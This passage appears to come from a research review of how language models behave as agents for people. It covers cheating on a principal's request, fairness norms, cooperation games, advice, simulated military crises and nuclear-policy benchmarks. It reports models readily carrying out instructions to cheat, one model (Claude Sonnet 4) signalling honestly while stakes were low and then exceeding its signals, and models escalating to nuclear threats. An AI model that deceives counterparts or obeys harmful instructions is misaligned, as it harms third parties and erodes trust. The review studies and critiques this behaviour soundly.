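The human and machine agents differed much more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a later one, although refusing cost them money. Out of 100 instructions, about 15 would ask for full cheating. Most of the models would carry out nearly all of these, and people would carry out four to six. The gap remained when people received instructions written for machines and vice versa.

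In the later task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax, so underreporting deprived the charity of money. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing, a lower rate than for requests to misreport a die roll.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the prompt. A general reminder about fairness and integrity reduced compliance in the die task. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but only when it came at the end of the user's own message. A company can't easily write such a ban for every form of cheating. The warnings affected GPT-4 more than the three newer models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones.

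Market pressure could favour obedient models. In another experiment, principals chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and they chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest people.

### What people consider fair from a model

A principal's instructions determine only one side of the exchange. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various choices are when a person makes them and when a language model makes them on that person's behalf.

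Participants rated each choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" (scored −1) to "very socially appropriate" (scored 1). They earned a bonus if a randomly selected rating matched the most common answer in their group. The ratings therefore measure what people believe others approve of, which is a common definition of a social norm.

In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated all 11 ways for a dictator to divide £10 in whole pounds. In the second, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse each possible offer in the ultimatum game. The table shows how the average rating changed when a model replaced a person in the role named at the top of each column.

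| Share for the other player, out of 10 | Dictator: making this split | Proposer: a person refusing this offer | Responder: refusing a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

After correction for multiple tests, the differences are significant for dictators who give between 0 and 7, and for refusals of a model's offers of 6 or more. They are also small, with even the largest less than a third of the 0.67 gap between neighbouring answers on the scale.

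Participants rated an even split the most appropriate choice for both people and models. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people especially dislike stingy splits from a model. But the rating of an even split also fell by 0.20 when a model made it, almost as much as that of any stingy split, so participants may partly have disapproved of letting a machine decide at all.

The ultimatum results are more surprising. People found it more acceptable to refuse a generous offer if it came from a model than if it came from a person, but this was not true of low offers. The researchers suggest that a model seems unfair to the person it acts for when it gives away more than half. But norms don't always predict choices. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier experiment with a repeated game, in which people refused generous offers from an AI less often than those from a person.

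People largely accepted models as enforcers of fairness. When a model refused a person's offer on behalf of someone else, people's ratings did not differ significantly from those for a human responder. In a separate regression, people rated refusing an offer of 0 or 2 about 0.1 less appropriate for a model than for a human, so they may still object slightly.

### Whether people cooperate with a machine

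People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a gap that researchers call the machine penalty. They observed it in experiments well before language models, and it could disadvantage someone who sends a model to deal with strangers on their behalf.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested whether GPT-4 could remove this penalty. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Each player earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the other earned 10. Before each choice, each player sent two messages to the other.

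The prompt assigned the model one of three characters. The cooperative character cared about both players' payoffs, the selfish one cared only about its own, and the fair one cared about both but put itself first. In half of the groups, participants knew whether they were playing people or "intelligent machines".

Participants who knew they were playing fair models cooperated about as often as those who played people. Cooperation was 0.52 standard deviations lower with cooperative models and 0.97 lower with selfish ones. People cooperated less with the selfish models because those models usually defected. The cooperative models almost always cooperated, and many people took advantage of them.

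Participants cooperated equally with people and fair models, but they made and broke agreements at different rates. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), reports that participants and fair models agreed to cooperate in 87.5% of rounds, more often than pairs of people did. But participants then broke these agreements more often than they broke agreements with other people. The additional agreements seem to have made up for a remaining penalty against the fair models.

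Fair models sometimes broke agreements too, and people cooperated most with models that broke them occasionally. Wang and colleagues suggest that this resembles human reciprocity. In the experiment, changing the model's character changed how people treated it. But it also changed the model's messages, so the broken promises may not have been the reason. A designer who only made a cooperative model break a few promises might gain nothing.

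Incentives can also remove the penalty against machine partners. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues ran a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with partners presented as machines, but only allowing both closed the gap with human partners.

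### What people expect of model opponents

How people treat a machine also depends on what they think it will do. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a guessing game. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. If everyone expects the others to reason this through, each player keeps lowering their guess until it reaches the equilibrium of 0.

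The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked 0 was 4.2% against other students and 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six explained that the models would reason their way to 0, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that all three players would share the prize.

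The evidence that people expect cooperation from models therefore comes from four students. The finding about rationality is based on more data, but every student played against people first and may have learned from those games. Without the one session that began with the relevant human game, the difference in average choices fell from 6 to 4.1 points and was no longer significant.

The students also overestimated these models. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both picked 50, and any lower number would have beaten them. The mistake did the students no harm in this game, but someone who wrongly expects a shrewd or generous counterpart in a negotiation may prepare poorly.

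How much people cooperate also depends on what kind of machine they think their partner is. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), participants cooperated less at the start of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a rule-based AI than with one described as a language model. Some said they wanted to make a good impression on the language model, which suggests they thought their behaviour could influence it.

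### Choosing with a model's advice

A person can ignore a model that only gives advice. The experiments suggest that people often like a model's advice but don't always follow it.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. This is a dictator game with a charity as the recipient. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a person, and a third decided alone. People preferred the model's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they chose to give. Each group had about 150 members before exclusions, enough to detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation but not a much smaller one.

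*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is a much broader study, with 1,500 participants, 30 standard choice problems from economics and related fields, and 10,000 conversations. The conversations brought people's choices closer together on average, even though the model favoured what each person was already inclined to do in all 30 problems. This runs against a common worry that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, will move people's choices further apart by encouraging selfish people to be selfish and generous people to be generous. Sycophantic advice can evidently still contain information or arguments that lead people towards a common answer.

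Advice can do harm when someone designs it to. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), 1,572 people read a short text, written by a person or an AI, that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. They then reported the result of a die roll for money. As the title indicates, AI-written advice could corrupt people. Together, the three experiments suggest that what the advice recommends matters more than whether a machine gives it.

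### When cooperation serves the principal

A cooperative adviser can make its principal richer or poorer, depending on the game. Generosity in a dictator game only costs the principal money, but a reasonable offer in an ultimatum game makes the other player less likely to refuse.

In a dilemma, the result depends on how others respond to the agent's reputation. Suppose a company sends a model to play Wang and colleagues' game against many customers, and a share p of them cooperate. The model's average earnings depend on its policy:

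- always cooperate: 10 + 60p
- always defect: 40 + 40p
- cooperate only with customers who will cooperate: 40 + 30p

For any fixed share p of customers who cooperate, defection earns the most. But customers who know the model's policy will react to it. If only 20% of them cooperate with a known defector, defection earns 48 points. To beat that, a model that always cooperates needs more than 63% of customers to cooperate, while a selective model needs only about 27%.

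The selective policy is attractive, but it requires the model to predict who will cooperate. Messages are a poor guide, since people in the experiment said 83% of the time that they intended to cooperate, and often defected anyway. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) raises a longer-term concern. A moral AI changes how others respond and what each side earns, so its use can gradually change which kinds of people are common in a population, even if nobody's preferences change.

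Telling a model to put its principal first doesn't solve the problem. Pal and colleagues found that instructing a model to maximise its own points can make it defect constantly, even where cooperation would earn more. A principal who gives a model the same instruction before it negotiates with a regular supplier could lose money as a result.

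## Simulated military crises

A model may also act for a government. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models as planners in a simulated conflict. Researchers study how models might behave in that role by running crisis simulations, multi-turn games in which models play the leaders of rival states. They mainly look for escalation, a move to a more forceful level of conflict, on a scale that runs from threats to nuclear use.

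### Two studies from 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight invented nations for 14 days, with one model playing all eight. Each nation had a history and goals, and some of the goals conflicted. Every day, each nation wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. GPT-3.5 then summarised the consequences for everyone. The researchers told the models that their actions had real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

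Each action had a severity score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The table shows averages over ten runs of a neutral scenario, in which no one had attacked beforehand. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

| Model | Escalation score per nation per day | Violent non-nuclear actions per run | Nuclear actions per run |
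|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

All the models built up their militaries, and no model's escalation score fell significantly over the 14 days in any scenario. But the average score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 without taking any violent action, because posturing and non-violent measures also raise the score. Llama 2 occasionally used nuclear weapons and still had the lowest score, partly because it took fewer than half as many actions as GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Base, which once justified a strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it," scored lower than GPT-3.5 despite taking 17 times as many nuclear actions.

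The summaries are another weakness, because a summary that exaggerates a threat could lead players to escalate when they otherwise would not have. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, gives this as one reason why no such game should inform policy without an auditable safety case, a structured argument that the use is acceptably safe.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players. The main human comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which Lamparth, Corso and colleagues divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams. In their scenario, a US carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and each team advises the US president. The team first sets rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. It then learns that the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and plans a response. For the comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o wrote the discussion for all six members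 of a team and stated the team's choices.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was also more likely than the other two to fire on the Chinese boats, so a model that resembled the experts overall was not necessarily cautious.

The study found mixed evidence on whether models are more aggressive than people, although *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites it as showing that they were significantly more aggressive. All three models were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. After opening with a de-escalatory choice, human teams turned aggressive in the second move 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the difference between people and GPT-4 is well within the margin of error. Asking for a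 longer discussion before the decision made the models more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts and left GPT-4o more aggressive than they were.

The simulated players gave few arguments in their discussions and rarely disagreed. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices, so a planner could not have used these models to find out how a hawkish government would react.

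### How Payne's crises worked

Payne tested three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The two sides resembled the Cold War superpowers. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while Beta had 347 warheads and a far larger army. Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own judgement and the other side's credibility.
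2. It predicted the other side's next action.
3. It announced a public signal of what it would do, and privately chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions at once and updated the territory each side held.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, based on the strategist Herman Kahn's 1965 ladder. They saw a description of each option but not its numerical value. The table shows some of the rungs.

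| Value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | eight concessions | from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to start line | forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 80 | Major conventional operations | full-scale assault |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Nuclear threat | aim at the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal |
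| 450 | Limited nuclear use | tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | aim at major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | prepare the strike and offer a last chance |
| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war | attack the capital and population centres |

The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two values. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the end won.

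Payne also added accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the models were prompted to consider it. Opponents read the accidents as deliberate.

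### Nuclear use by model

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how many of those sides reached each level at least once.

| Model | 450 or above ("tactical use") | 850 or above ("strategic threat") | 1,000 (all-out war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out strikes, which make it look the most reckless in the last column, came from the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen the final warning (950) in one game and the expanded campaign (725) in the other. In a few footnotes, Payne writes that it chose 1,000, which contradicts the main text. The ladder supports the main text, since 950 is one rung below all-out war and 725 is three, both within the range of an accident. The only deliberate all-out strike came from Gemini, on the fourth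 turn of a scenario in which intelligence reports said the enemy was about to attack.

Claude never reached 1,000, but it made strategic threats in nine of its 14 appearances. In its reasoning, it described the threat to cities as a way to show resolve without using strategic weapons.

### The 95% figure

The most widely quoted result is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne called nuclear use "near-universal". The 95% counts games in which at least one side reached 450 or above, which happened in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went above nuclear signalling. The figures for each model are lower because they count each side separately. Of the 42 sides, 32 (76%) reached 450 or above, so both sides did in 12 games and only one side did in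 the other eight.

The word "use" is less accurate than the arithmetic, because the count includes everything from 450 upwards, even the threats at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires a weapon. Payne reports three cases in which a side made a strategic threat before any nuclear weapon had been used. If those cases came from three separate games and nobody fired a nuclear weapon later in any of them, nuclear weapons were actually used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. The count probably also includes some accidents, as the count of GPT-5.2's all-out strikes does.

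Nuclear weapons featured in most games but not in most turns. The models made about 650 choices. Payne lists 28 choices at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and each side could add at most one more on the final turn of a game. The total is therefore at most 70, or about 11% of all choices.

### Deadlines

Nine games had no deadline in their scenario, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out wins and losses from games in which a model played against itself.

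| Model | Average action level, no deadline | Average action level, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline. It reached 450 or above in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Opponents were unprepared for this after its earlier restraint. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then won with a strategic threat.

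The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the results. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive, and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The clearest evidence for the deadline's effect comes from a contest over mineral deposits, whose scenario text didn't mention nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used them, reasoning on the last turn that "there is no future turn to recover". But that scenario also gave everything to the side with more territory at the deadline.

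A known last turn was not enough by itself to make GPT-5.2 escalate. Models in the other games knew that play would stop after 40 turns at the latest. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game reached turn 40 with one side slowly losing ground, and neither side used a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 seems to have escalated only when the scenario made the ending decisive.

### Signals and actions

Payne counted a signal as honest if the action that followed was within 50 points of it.

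| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200, but went further than the signal 70% of the time when the action was between 200 and 500. Payne concludes that Claude built trust while the stakes were low and exploited it once they were high. Claude's written reasoning sometimes supports this. In one game it wrote that a "dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation", referring to its opponent's expectation of restraint.

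The percentages are weaker evidence of a plan, because the ladder's values are unevenly spaced. Conventional options are mostly 10 points apart, so a model could announce border incursions (50), launch a full-scale assault (80) and still count as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one option counts as a mismatch. Sorting by the action taken adds to the effect, because even a model whose actions differed from its signals at random would tend to have exceeded its signals whenever its action was unusually high.

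### The concessions nobody made

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action the models took was to return to the start line, which made up about 7% of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that the models predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

A simpler explanation lies in the rules. Against an opponent who launches a full-scale assault (80), a side that returns to its start line (0) loses territory based on a gap of 80, while a side that makes a moderate withdrawal (−53) loses it based on a gap of 133. Withdrawing saves some wear on that side's forces, but it can't end the crisis because the rules don't allow a settlement. The rules also have no penalty for deaths. A side could win with an all-out strike as long as the other side didn't launch one in the same turn. Every scenario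 text also described failure as a disaster, such as the loss of key allies or the end of the regime.

Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down. After an action at 125 or above, the other side chose a milder action on its next turn 25% of the time. After an action at 450 or above, the rate was 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in the appendix. Since backing down means losing territory, these low rates may reflect the scoring as much as the models' attitude to threats.

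*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, every game between different models had a winner.

### The dispute over causes

Rivera and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they end. Panda and Reddie develop this idea in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, but they keep their doubts to private meetings that are not in the training data. A model trained on this record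 would learn much more about making threats than about accepting defeat. Panda and Reddie call this explanation plausible but stress its uncertainty.

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, propose a different cause in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. They ran three versions of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. In the first, the models set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red also received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

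League and Dawson conclude that escalation may come from the objective a game sets rather than the model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and concede that so few runs can't settle the question. Their games also differed from Payne's because the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. A list that is mostly threats and attacks might encourage escalation, but Red escalated in the third version without a list, so one isn't necessary for escalation.

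They propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether moves are free or listed and whether goals are chosen or assigned. That would show how much the structure of the game matters, but it would do little to test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because the training text would be the same in every run. Testing it would require training copies of a model on different texts, as Kumar and colleagues did with invented documents to study trust. None of these crisis studies has done this with writing about deterrence.

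The two explanations are also compatible. An instruction to win may lead a model to escalate because the strategy texts it learned from describe escalation as the way to win. League and Dawson's own Napoleonic wargames give some evidence that training text plays a role. Their models had France invade Russia in 1812 every time, whatever was happening in the game.

Post-training also matters. GPT-4-Base chose nuclear action about 7% of the time in Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario, while GPT-4 never did. The comparison is not exact, because the base model had a shorter record of past events and was worse at following instructions, but the difference is very large. Payne likewise suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that imminent defeat could overcome this reluctance, but admits that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

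### Simple changes that reduce escalation

If the set-up causes much of the escalation, changing the set-up should reduce it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model. They tried changes that need no technical skill and ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
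|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add about 50 words of advice on escalation | | 8% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request for thoughts on de-escalation also removed nuclear strikes, which had occurred about six times over the ten unmodified runs. Scores still rose over the 14 days, whichever change was made.

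Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict models in national security are therefore premature, but their evidence is too narrow to support this conclusion. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test, expecting a model with little safety training to escalate faster than the ones in the original study. But its unmodified escalation score was 6.37, lower than GPT-4's 9.8 and less than a third of GPT-3.5's. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a nation that gave its rivals everything they wanted would have received a very low escalation score.

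The effect of temperature may differ in other models. A low temperature removes rare strikes from a model that usually chooses talks, but it would make a model that tends to strike do so more consistently.

The request to think about de-escalation probably works because it changes what the model is trying to do. In League and Dawson's third game, a sentence about winning had the opposite effect and led to nuclear use. Elbaum and Panter tested the de-escalation request only in the neutral scenario, but a government relying on it would need to know what happens when the model is also told to win.

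### Does cooperation in games predict restraint?

If cooperativeness were a general trait, the models that cooperate most in economic games should also be the most restrained in a crisis. Payne sees "striking parallels" with the evolutionary tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran in 2025, where OpenAI's models were trusting and Google's were ruthless. The parallel does not hold for Anthropic's models. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of the three models after a partner exploited it, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached the nuclear levels of Payne's ladder more often than either rival.

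Other studies in this field tested the same models that Payne used, or close to it:

| Model | In repeated dilemmas | In Payne's crises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | played Forgiver under neutral instructions, defected when told to maximise its points (Pal and colleagues) | 86% of sides at 450 or above, 64% at 850 or above |
| Gemini 3 Flash | cooperated 84% of the time after cooperation, almost never after defection (Affonso) | 79% and 29%, with one deliberate all-out strike |
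| GPT-5.2 | defected in the last round even against generous partners (de Melo and colleagues) | 64% and 36%, almost all of it under deadlines |

Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest case against a general trait. Its forgiving play under neutral instructions did not predict its conduct in the crises. Its play when the instructions added "Maximize your own number of points" would have predicted that conduct better, because Payne's scenarios also gave each side something to win.

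The other companies' models fit this pattern loosely. With the same added sentence, Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting constantly, while GPT-5 kept cooperating. In Payne's games without deadlines, Gemini 3 Flash was about as forceful as Claude, and GPT-5.2 was much more restrained. But the two comparisons use different versions of the models, and with only three companies, the same one would have the most restrained model in both by chance one time in three.

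The payoffs also differ from those of the repeated dilemma to which Payne compares the crises. The score is territory, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and mutual cooperation earns nothing. Territory stays about the same whether both sides hold back or both threaten each other's cities. A model that chooses only by score gains nothing from mutual restraint, however well it can reason about reciprocity. It would hold back only if it gave weight to something the game doesn't count, such as the people who would die.

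GPT-5.2's behaviour without deadlines is the best evidence of restraint in the tournament. It lost all four games it played against other models under this condition, and its reasoning often included avoiding nuclear use as a goal. Most of that restraint disappeared under deadlines, though it still described its strikes as limited to military targets.

A fairer test would use the same version of a model and the same stated goal in both a dilemma and a crisis, and would let both sides in the crisis gain from a settlement. None of these studies has done that.

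## Advice on nuclear and foreign policy

In Payne's crises, every move changed what happened next, so a model's record also depended on its opponent. When a model instead advises a government on a single decision, it reads about a situation, recommends one action to a named state and never sees the consequences. Researchers can repeat such a question thousands of times and vary only one detail, but the answers don't show how the advice would change once the other side responded.

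### Force, agreements and alliances

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios, 100 each on military escalation, intervention abroad, international agreements and alliances. They filled in different countries to turn these scenarios into 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal, and the disputed land holds valuable resources. The model can advise that country to accept the border or to send troops into the area. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and sells AI products to governments.

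The models differed significantly only on escalation. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added an eighth model, DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory. On agreements, all seven original models recommended cooperation to each of the study's five main countries more than 75% of the time.

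The number of options affected how aggressive a model looked. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was restraint, but it usually recommended a threat when that was also an option.

### The nuclear benchmark

The two organisations then turned to nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used 151 scenarios in four areas:

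| Area | Scenarios | What the model can recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | no escalation, conventional threat, conventional force, nuclear threat or nuclear use |
| Arms control | 25 | cooperate with an agreement or decline |
| Non-proliferation | 25 | no, moderate or strong intervention against another state's nuclear programme |
| Proliferation | 25 | pursue nuclear weapons or not |

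Varying the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times between July and October 2026, giving 380,560 responses. A program shuffled the options before every run.

In one escalation scenario, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons. The options range from avoiding any escalation to launching a nuclear first strike. When the country was the United States and the enemy was China, Gemini recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued.

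The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of escalation responses that recommend a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The percentages in the next table weight each scenario equally.

| Model | No escalation | Nuclear threat | Nuclear use | Declines arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 7.7% | 0.7% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 9.9% | 0% | 54% |
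| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 11.3% | 1.9% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 15.1% | below 0.01% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 45% | 14.6% | 0.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 19.6% | 0.8% | 53% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 21.9% | 1.0% | 72% |

The nuclear-option rate ranges from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Two of the five options are nuclear, so picking at random would give 40%, and every model chooses them less often than that. Almost all the nuclear answers are threats. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisers that suggest threats this readily could help make them seem normal. In Payne's crises, threats rarely made the other side back down.

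These figures are much lower than one reported earlier in the year. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary published before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, described a seven-model nuclear study in which DeepSeek recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time. In the later benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.2 did so less than 1% of the time. The commentary doesn't name the version of DeepSeek, so either the model or the test may have changed. It also presented nuclear escalation as a problem mainly with Chinese models. In the new results, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek have the highest rates, but Baidu's ERNIE, which is also Chinese, has the lowest.

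### Restrained in a crisis, reluctant on arms control

In Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model but declined arms control 69% of the time. Claude had one of the lowest nuclear-option rates but declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A test of crisis behaviour alone would not have shown how often these models declined arms control. *Introducing NDM Bench* warns against treating the results as a ranking of which models are fit for nuclear decision support.

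The arms control rates may exaggerate how much the models oppose agreements, because the only choices were to cooperate or decline, and real negotiators usually ask for better terms. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. They chose it in only 12 of 64 escalation responses.

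The wording of the prompts may also have biased the models' recommendations. Every arms control and proliferation prompt included a sentence about domestic opinion. In the published arms control example, a country is deciding whether to join a ban on nuclear tests, and the sentence states that joining could give its rivals an advantage. In the published proliferation example, officials object that building a bomb would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The models recommended against building nuclear weapons in at least 99% of proliferation responses. Because no version of the prompts omitted these sentences, it is unclear how much they contributed to either result.

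### Asking the same question five times

An adviser that recommends talks on one run and a nuclear threat on the next is hard to rely on. Jensen and colleagues therefore measured run-to-run agreement, or how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Across all models, the five answers matched on 43% of escalation prompts. On 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

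| Model | All five answers match | Mixes nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 0.78 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 0.62 |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 0.46 |

Five matching answers is a demanding standard, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At least four of the five answers matched on 67% of escalation prompts, so most models usually had one dominant answer. But occasional departures from that answer matter when one of them is a nuclear threat. If a model recommends a nuclear option in one run out of ten, a user who asks once has a 90% chance of not seeing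 that recommendation, and a tester who asks five times still has a 59% chance of not seeing it.

The last column corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

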